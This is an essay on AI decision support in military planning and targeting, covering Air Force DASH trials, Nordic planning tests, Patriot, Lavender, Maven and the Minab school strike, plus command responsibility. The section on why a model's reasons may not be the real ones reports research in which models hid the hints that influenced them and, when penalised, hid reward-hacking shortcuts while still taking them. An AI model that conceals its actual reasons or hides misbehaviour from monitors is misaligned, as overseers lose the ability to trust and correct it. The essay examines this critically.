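Someone has to be able to identify the 1,800 invalid proposals among the 6,000 generated in an hour. If the 6,000 proposals were divided equally among 20 problems, each problem would have 300, of which 90 would be invalid. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each proposal would need 50 hours to check them all.

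In practice, a battle manager would read only the top of each list, so how often the top few options are valid matters much more than the number of options. If the ranking were unrelated to validity, the first option would be invalid for about six of the 20 problems, and a good ranking would lower that number.

The single correction also shows how machine errors differ from human ones. If it would have raised validity from 70% to 90%, two thirds of the invalid recommendations, or 1,200 of the 1,800 in the example, came from the same fault. An officer who missed the fault once would probably miss it again, and a second officer with the same training might miss it too. But an engineer who found it could remove all 1,200 errors at once.

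Many of the DASH 2 tools gave reasons for their rankings. A battle manager described these reasons to DefenseScoop, which reported that they gave people more confidence in their decisions. No published account of DASH 2 or any other round reports a comparison of the same tool with and without explanations, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that it was.

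### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. For a bomber attack, a tool had to propose several routes, each with its own timing, risks and supporting aircraft. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. The battle managers came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People using traditional methods took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

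Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described several of its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97% figure is the best score among several tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others alongside it. Most of the human planners were used to air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

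People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target. People forgot or misremembered some of it under deliberate time pressure. The company behind the best tool had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use.

The preparation of the data is probably the most serious limitation. In a war, data would arrive late and in several formats, and the company's engineers might not have time to tidy it. It was fair to test officers on unfamiliar problems, since they would face those in a war too, but the comparison would have been fairer if they had been given the same prepared data in a searchable form, because much of their difficulty was in remembering it.

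The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. In the previous round, a proposal had ignored cloud. Because the simulation of weather was limited, the 97% figure is weak evidence that such errors had stopped.

The two percentages compare the machine's plans with plans people made without it, so they do not measure how well officers and software perform together. In the formula for team accuracy, the best tool's p would be 0.97. An officer who wrongly rejected 2% of the valid plans would have to catch about 65% of the invalid ones to avoid lowering overall accuracy. People who made valid plans only 48% of the time might struggle to do that, though checking a plan can be easier than making one.

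Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to start with narrow uses of AI, where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can check it. DASH 3 tested nearly the opposite case, because officers needed the software most on the problems they knew least about, where they are also least able to catch its mistakes.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Having officers complete such drafts may be safer than having them accept or reject finished plans, because they must work through a plan to complete it. However, Ohlund expects the division of work to change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he distinguishes between a person who helps to create the options ("in the loop") and one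 who makes final decisions after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced them ("on the loop"). Working "on the loop" is faster, but it removes the work that teaches an officer why a plan makes sense.

None of the six company tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Combining the tools in 2026

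In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built the full plan. Different companies made them, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Air Force battle managers and Space Force personnel looked for weaknesses in the software's logic.

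According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. He was describing only his own team, which had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

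Combining tools makes their errors harder to trace. If three tools were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These numbers are illustrative, and a later tool might correct an earlier one. But an explanation from the last tool would probably start from the options that tool was given, so it might include good reasons for sending a jammer with two fighters without revealing that an earlier tool had misidentified the target.

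The next DASH round, in July 2026, again dealt with recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

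Validity may also become harder to define, because Ohlund wants to give officers ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but evaluators can't simply mark a plan as valid or invalid. They could still check whether officers noticed that a rule had changed and stopped following recommendations that broke the new rule.

### Planning trials on the ground

The language model that the Swedish agency FOI adapted for tactical planning is closer to an ordinary chatbot. Seventy-one participants tried it in two studies, one on a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad and the other on an army tactics course in Skövde. FOI surveyed and observed the participants and held group interviews.

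Nordic Defence Sector reports that officers found the model most useful for searching and summarising long orders, manuals and regulations. Several also used it as a sounding board for ideas. But officers found it hard to write good instructions, and many felt that checking the answers took too long. The model was also poor at analysing maps and images, which is a serious weakness in tactical planning because planners have to decide where units should go.

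The complaint about checking is important because it can cancel the main benefit:

time saved = time to do the work by hand − time to write instructions − time to check the answer

Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to find and summarise the rules for a river crossing. With the model, writing instructions takes five minutes and checking the answer takes 30, so the officer saves five minutes. An officer who skips the check saves 35. Officers under time pressure therefore have an incentive to skip it, despite FOI's call for careful human oversight.

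FOI concluded that language models can already help with tactical planning, especially at higher headquarters, which handle more text. It wants future tools to have access to data from battlefield sensors, which would help with maps but also give officers more information to verify. FOI also used commercial models and warned that they create risks to confidentiality.

The Swedish and Norwegian defence universities tried an AI decision support system in June 2025 during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise at Kjevik in Norway. Norwegian master's students in military studies acted as headquarters staff. Three teams planned for the same scenario. One followed NATO's planning method without AI, another followed it with AI, and the third used AI with a method based on systems thinking and design.

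The NATO-method team that had AI used it continuously. According to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise*, the team's members felt that the AI reduced their mental workload, gave them better support for decisions and gradually deepened their understanding of the problem. The design team used the system less because its format did not suit how they worked. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bovet Emanuel, a Swedish researcher involved in the test, said that users needed some technical understanding and had to be willing to divide the work differently.

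The universities had one team per method, so they could not separate the effect of the AI from differences between the teams. They also had no team using the design method without AI for comparison. The test is better evidence of how people adopt a tool than of whether they plan better with it. Its most useful finding is probably the poor fit with the design method. Software built around one planning method could discourage a staff from using another, even when the other suits the problem better.

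American army tests have similar limits. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the Army's staff college between a 14-student staff and a two-student team with AI. The teams differed in both size and tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three members of a brigade staff report that their staff used AI at a training centre in Louisiana to produce three complete orders in about 23 hours each. They thought this was much faster than most brigade staffs manage, but no comparison staff did the same work without AI.

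### Why a model's reasons may not be the real ones

Ohlund's team watched for "hallucinations", or invented output, during DASH 3 and saw none. That is reassuring about the facts in the plans, but an explanation can contain only true statements and still be unfaithful to how the software made its choice. For example, enemy artillery may cover the western bridge, as given in the software's explanation, even if the software chose the eastern bridge for another reason.

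The reason lies in how language models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the network uses all the text so far to compute how likely every possible next token is, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. If an officer asks why the plan uses the eastern bridge, the plan is already part of that text. The model then produces a likely justification for it. In symbols, with P for probability and the vertical bar meaning "given", the software picks the answer from

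P(reason | orders, plan)

This calculation does not require the stated reason to match what led to the plan. The model was trained on many texts in which people justify plans, so it can produce a good military argument for either bridge. The stated reason may still be correct, because the same network generates both the plan and the explanation, but the officer cannot tell from the wording whether it is.

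Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The process then has two stages:

P(reasoning | orders), then P(plan | orders, reasoning)

This is an improvement because the reasoning can now affect the plan. But "orders" is still in the second expression, so something in the orders can influence the plan directly without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose the file includes a colonel's note that he favours the eastern bridge. The model might choose that bridge because of the note but write only about artillery.

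Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for such unstated influences in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One kind of hint was a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right, much like the colonel's note. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

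Both models are now old, and they were tested on multiple-choice questions rather than battle plans. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it may need to write down intermediate steps to produce a complicated movement plan. If so, its reasoning is likely to reveal more, but could still leave out a simple influence such as a superior's preference, which a commander who wants independent advice most needs to know about.

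Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but it did not necessarily take fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It had probably learned to avoid the penalty by leaving out admissions. Google cites this accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

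An armed force could easily make the same mistake deliberately. If officers reject plans whose reasons sound unmilitary, and developers train the model on those rejections, it may learn to write acceptable reasons without making better plans. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model on whether its plans work and not on its written reasoning.

### What officers can check instead

Officers can check sources without knowing how the model works. If each statement in a summary links to the paragraph of the order it came from, an officer can compare the two in seconds, which would address much of the Swedish officers' complaint about time. For intelligence, the link should also show the report's age and whether another source merely repeats it. A correct source shows that a statement has support, but not that it affected the plan.

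Assumptions are more revealing because officers can change them. If the software gives enemy artillery as its reason for avoiding the western bridge, a staff officer can remove the artillery from the scenario and run it again. If the software still avoids that bridge, the artillery was probably not the deciding reason. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the officer should run each version several times. If, for example, the software chose the eastern bridge in nine out of ten runs with the artillery and eight out of ten without it, the officer would have little reason to believe the explanation. A planning staff may have the minutes this test takes, but the officer at the camp gate does not.

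An ordinary program can check many constraints for officers, such as whether each aircraft has enough fuel, whether a bridge can carry a tank, and whether a weapon works in the forecast weather. People can read the program's rules, and its checks do not depend on the planning model's own account. If one rule caught all 1,200 proposals with the shared fault in the DASH 2 example, the officers would be left with 4,800 proposals, 600 of them invalid, and the invalid share would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

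The remaining 600 would be harder to find because they would not break any written rule. Some might depend on the enemy acting as predicted, and others might follow the commander's orders but not serve their purpose. Officers would have more time to look for those errors if software had already checked the fuel and the weather.

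## Targeting support in combat: Patriot, Lavender and Maven

A bad plan in the planning trials could lose at most a simulated aircraft, but people in combat have been acting on mistaken advice from targeting software for decades. Some of the best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

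Patriot is an air defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a missile. The crew then decides whether to fire, or lets the system fire automatically. In 2003 the computer classified objects using rules that engineers had written, so the opacity of neural networks was not a factor.

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew took the symbol on their screen to mean that a missile was heading towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. They fired and killed both men on board the Tornado.

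The Patriot crew knew little beyond what the screen showed. The Tornado had not answered the battery's identification signal, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed without the airmen noticing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of friendly air traffic.

The board found several causes and did not blame the crew, who had followed the rules for self-defence. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

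An explanation on the screen might have made things worse. A message such as "descending towards the radar, no reply to identification signal" would have been true and would have accurately reflected the computer's rules, but it would have made a missile seem more likely. The crew needed to know that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could meet the same criteria. Crews need to learn this in training, because nobody can absorb it in a minute.

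On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But it also found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

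Those numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for very accurate software. Suppose every sortie passed a Patriot radar and the computer mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. It would classify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, but it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had seen only the 99.99% figure would trust an alarm far too much.

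The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that this control has a limit, because some missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. People then have to exercise control in advance, mainly by setting the system's criteria, and much of the trouble in 2003 began with those criteria.

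### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

Lavender, an Israeli system, was used to target people on the ground, and officers could have taken much longer to check those targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation into Lavender's use in Gaza, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A sample check had found it right about 90% of the time, and early in the war officers received permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Wilbanks and Chappell also cite reports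 that the military treated Lavender's output much like a human decision.

The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts overlap, because a database that cross-references sources can also supply a list of names. They disagree more sharply about what officers did with the names. The military has not published records that would settle this, so outsiders can't verify either the 20 seconds or the 90%. The six officers are the only source for those figures, but not for the existence of such tools, since Human Rights Watch (2026) says it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools.

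If the figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people (10% of 37,000), though not all of them were necessarily attacked. One person could have checked all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. But a check that the target is a man catches an error only when the software has marked a woman. Such a check would miss most of the system's errors, even though a log would show a human approval for every name.

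### How Maven turns sensor data into a target

Project Maven, the American counterpart, is better documented, partly because its supporters are keen to demonstrate it. It began in 2017 by flagging objects in surveillance footage. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, now supports most of the work between receiving an image and ordering a strike.

The software first converts data to a common format and combines them into one map of the battlefield. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the data include radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications.

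Next, neural networks trained on at least four million labelled pictures of military objects search the images. The screen outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and places that must not be attacked in blue. If a yellow box appears around what looks like a missile launcher, an analyst can select it and nominate it as a target.

A nomination enters a queue, where officers can approve it, reject it or change its priority. The software suggests which unit is best placed to strike and drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapon. After a person approves the strike, Maven can send the order directly to the weapon system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this process in a video that ABC 17 News describes. He summed up selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" and said the process had previously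 involved eight or nine separate systems.

People can intervene at several points, but they answer different questions at each one. The analyst who nominates the launcher has to decide whether it is a launcher. Someone choosing between two aircraft is thinking about fuel and weapons, and may assume that the analyst has already settled what the object is. Three approvals can therefore include only one check of the most important fact, which is whether the object is a launcher.

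Some targets come from records that intelligence agencies keep on fixed sites, such as headquarters and naval bases, rather than from a neural network's detections. Each record includes a code for the type of site, and planners build strike lists from these records over several years. Maven can display both kinds of target on the same map. A heatmap could help an analyst judge a launcher that a network has just detected, but it would not help with a building listed because of a ten-year-old record.

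The role of the language models in Maven is less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, used in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify "points of interest". Both reports could be true if a suggestion counts as a target only once an officer nominates it. How much this distinction matters depends on how often officers reject suggestions, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

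Most of the American armed forces now use Maven, according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme by September, and the US Army said it would add Maven to its training. NATO's version, which serves the alliance's operational command, received initial security approval in six months and full approval in a year. CSET notes that such approval can take 18 months on American networks. These approvals mainly concern network security and do not measure how often officers notice a wrong target.

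### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven helped make this pace possible. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in one program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes.

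On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reports put the death toll at between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children. Just Security sets out the evidence that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base the same day, and experts who examined pictures of fragments said the fragments were consistent with Tomahawk parts.

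The school stood less than 100 yards from the base and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

A preliminary American inquiry traced the strike to an out-of-date code in Defense Intelligence Agency records, which still listed the building as military. Later reports revealed that the information needed to correct the record already existed. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The people who later approved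 the target apparently never saw the note.

There was also too much to review. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of these or had been on a list since it was inside the base.

The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Crust News (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, but that the Pentagon would hold it back until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. Most of what the public knows about the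 investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials.

### What part AI played in Minab

Nothing published so far shows that an AI model picked out the school. The building's military label came from an old intelligence record. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. These officials may have wanted to protect a system that the Pentagon was expanding, but the old record and the analyst's note support their account.

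Reports in September described a smaller, indirect role for AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased review. Those officials cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, so the headline overstates the findings.

CCTV reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information in the intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, this overreliance was a case of automation bias. The staff would have had a wrong mental model of the software and taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the intelligence had been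 checked.

In July, however, CNN had published an account that is hard to reconcile with this one. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three unnamed sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, that officials set them aside for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. Perhaps one system gave a warning while staff expected it from another, which gave none.

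The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. Engineers could add a warning if the software gave none, but if people ignored the warning, a better display would achieve little unless someone also had the authority and time to hold back the strike.

An explanation of why the school was on the list would probably not have saved it. It would have included the apparent real reason, a Revolutionary Guards naval facility and an intelligence record, but still been wrong about the building. Comparing a recent photograph with an old one would have been much more useful. According to Semafor, specialists can compare satellite images in fine detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Without that comparison, reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt it.

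Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not publicly answered in any detail, and it has not disclosed whether the software gave the site a priority, who approved it or how long they spent on it. A log of recommendations and human actions, if one exists, could contain most of this information.

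### The hearing of September 2026

Congress itself knew little about the use of AI in the war. Even the members best placed to find out did not know how it was being used, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Another House body, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, held a public hearing on 16 September 2026. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), said the hearing would examine decision support systems, targeting tools and gaps in the law.

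According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. In a statement published by Amnesty International USA, civil society groups went further, arguing that language models generate targets at a speed and scale that leave too little room to tell civilians from fighters and to take the precautions that the law of war requires.

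The witness list included no serving officials and no one from Palantir, so no one who runs the system could answer these warnings from experience at the hearing. Retired officers have made the case for the system elsewhere. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, thinks the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls that process. In Congress, Representative Rob Wittman has said he is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes.

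The defenders have one good argument from Minab, where the mistake came from an old record that people had failed to correct. Software that compares satellite images could have detected a new wall and a football pitch. Votel's point about data applies here, because no staff can regularly re-examine thousands of buildings by hand.

The Minab strike is harder to reconcile with Deptula's line. As far as is publicly known, AI only supported the targeting process, and people approved the strike. A human in the loop offers little protection if that person relies on the same outdated record as the software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that machine-learning systems are hard to predict in unfamiliar conditions, though it accepts that there is a serious case for using them.

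### How much time a reviewer has

Whether a person's approval amounts to control depends partly on a simple sum:

review time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ targets nominated

The table uses illustrative staffing and review times. It assumes that 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day on reviews, or 240 hours in total. Each officer needs one minute to read the software's explanation, four to check the age and origin of the intelligence, and five to compare a recent image with an older one, so a full review takes ten minutes. The first row is close to the number of targets that American forces struck on the first day in Iran. The other two correspond to rates that published reports have given for Maven, the last as a future possibility.

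| Targets nominated in a day | Review time per target | What an officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | The full review |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | Read the explanation and start one check |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds | Read part of the explanation |

With this staff, officers must skip some checks if there are more than 1,440 targets a day. Above 14,400, they do not have time even to read the explanation. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each approve every target, the limits are lower, because the three would share the 14.4 minutes in the first row and have less than five minutes each.

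The middle row may be the most dangerous, because the process would still look careful. An officer with 2.9 minutes can read a reason for every target, but doing so uses a third of the time available for looking at anything else. As in the experiment by Loft and colleagues, reading an explanation could replace an independent check, in this case looking at the photograph that would have exposed the mistake.

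Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, concludes that Western armed forces cannot maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. One of his examples is the British practice of having a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. The second question can take longer than the first, since a lawful strike may still lose an ally's support, and the ten-minute review above leaves no time to consider that question.

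The calculation alone does not explain Minab. Planners can review fixed sites before a war begins, so the first day's pace matters less for fixed sites than for a launcher that appeared that morning. If the same 20 officers had spent ten hours a day for three weeks on 1,000 fixed targets, they would have had more than four hours for each. Staffing cuts and the last-minute addition of hundreds of sites reduce that time, but officers could still have compared two photographs.

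Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. An ordinary program could list the sites whose records nobody has re-verified for five years. If 50 of 1,000 sites were on that list, spending an hour on each would take 50 hours. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's platform already gave such warnings, so a commander would also need a rule that no strike goes ahead until someone has dealt with the warning.

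## Who answers for a decision that followed AI advice

Suppose a colonel approves a strike on a warehouse because software ranked it as a likely rocket store, and the missile kills 40 people sheltering inside. Whether the colonel broke the law depends on what a commander must do before an attack and on what this colonel could have known at the time. Whether the colonel deserves the blame is a separate and harder question.

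### Three duties before an attack

The main rules are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts three basic duties as binding. Distinction means commanders may attack only people taking part in the fighting and objects that serve a military purpose. Proportionality forbids an attack if a commander should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

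Software can help with distinction, but the labels it assigns do not determine legal status. At a 2023 session that the Asser Institute reported on, Neil Davison of the ICRC called an algorithm's output a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. Software may detect a tank or a man with a rifle, but whether a commander may attack the man at that moment depends on what he is doing and who is nearby. Davison also warned that a network could learn an unlawful rule, such as treating armed men of a certain age in a certain area as targets. Under the treaty, commanders must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so a score of 80% does not settle whether the person is a civilian.

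For proportionality, much depends on how the software presents its estimate. A program that predicts civilian deaths might calculate

expected deaths = sum over all cases of (probability of the case × deaths in that case)

If there is a 90% chance that the warehouse is empty and a 10% chance that 40 people are inside, the expected number of people is four. The program would also give four for a building where four civilians certainly live. The colonel should treat the two buildings differently, because one more drone flight could show whether anyone is in the warehouse. If the display shows only "4", the colonel can't see the uncertainty that makes another flight worthwhile.

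AI can make more precautions feasible, but it can also leave less time for them. If a program can compare old and new images of a building in seconds, a commander who does not run it has a weaker excuse. But faster software also produces more targets, and Davison asked whether the law in effect limits how fast targeting can go. For targets that can wait, it probably should. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute because they believed a missile was coming, whereas a staff that nominates 5,000 buildings in a day has created its own shortage of time and should not be able to use that as an excuse afterwards.

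### Judging a commander afterwards

Courts assess commanders on the information they had, not on what investigators found later. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were about to pursue him. An American court at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because his mistake was honest in the circumstances as they appeared to him.

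A commander's honesty is not always enough. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes proportionality as a judgement that commanders must make themselves but that others measure against a "reasonable military commander". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have concluded from reasonable use of the available information. If the colonel's screen showed that the picture of the warehouse was three years old, a court could ask why the colonel did not request a new one.

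This makes the display part of the evidence. It also gives commanders an incentive to receive fewer warnings, because they then have fewer to explain. The duty to verify limits that incentive, since a commander can't choose to remain ignorant, but it does little about warnings that somebody else left out of the software.

Criminal law can also leave nobody answerable for a death. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so a careful officer who makes a mistake has usually committed no crime. Commanders can also be guilty because they failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but that rule does not apply to software errors because software cannot commit a crime. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, whether or not any individual is at fault.

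### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do, and Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For software that only advises, it would run as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. The colonel could not foresee this mistake, because the recommendation looked just like the correct ones.
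3. The developers could not foresee it either, because the network learned its own patterns from data.
4. The software can't answer for anything.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths.

An officer who follows AI advice may be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong but can know that some will be. If 5% of the software's strike recommendations are wrong, an officer who accepts 100 of them without checking should expect about five wrong strikes. The officer can fairly be held accountable for accepting recommendations unchecked, even without being able to predict which strikes would be wrong.

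The argument is stronger if the colonel did check. Suppose the colonel asked for a new image, consulted a lawyer and found nothing suspicious. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same would be true if a usually reliable informant had been wrong about the warehouse, and blameless mistakes of that kind happened in war long before AI. Opacity adds a further difficulty, because an officer can ask an informant how he knows something but may not get a useful answer from a neural network.

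In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a responsibility gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a system. They are right that people are always involved, but identifying those people does not settle how much blame each deserves. If one person selected the training data, another approved the software, a third cut the review staff and the colonel pressed the button, each may have acted fairly reasonably even though together they killed 40 people.

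Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Devitt uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A sane and well-meaning officer can end up in this position because the information system left them too small a part in the decision. Devitt compares the problem to informed consent in medicine. A commander's approval means little if the briefing was incomplete, just as a patient's signature means little if the doctor left out the main risk.

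### Wood's case against demanding explanations

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explainable AI is mostly not the remedy for the gap, even if opacity causes it. Wood, a philosopher, argues that soldiers need to be able to predict a system, and that they can learn to do so without knowing why it behaves as it does.

Wood begins with weapons that contain little or no AI. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and some ships' guns judge incoming objects mainly by speed and heading. A crew that knows when such a weapon goes wrong can use it responsibly without an explanation. Even when a system is opaque, its opacity may not matter much. The AI pilots DARPA has developed for dogfights are probably hard to explain, but a dogfight between jets offers little opportunity to mistake a civilian for an enemy.

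Other premises are that nobody reads an explanation while a weapon operates without supervision, and that an explanation written beforehand would be either too long to use or incomplete, because it would have to cover every angle, lighting condition and temperature the weapon might meet.

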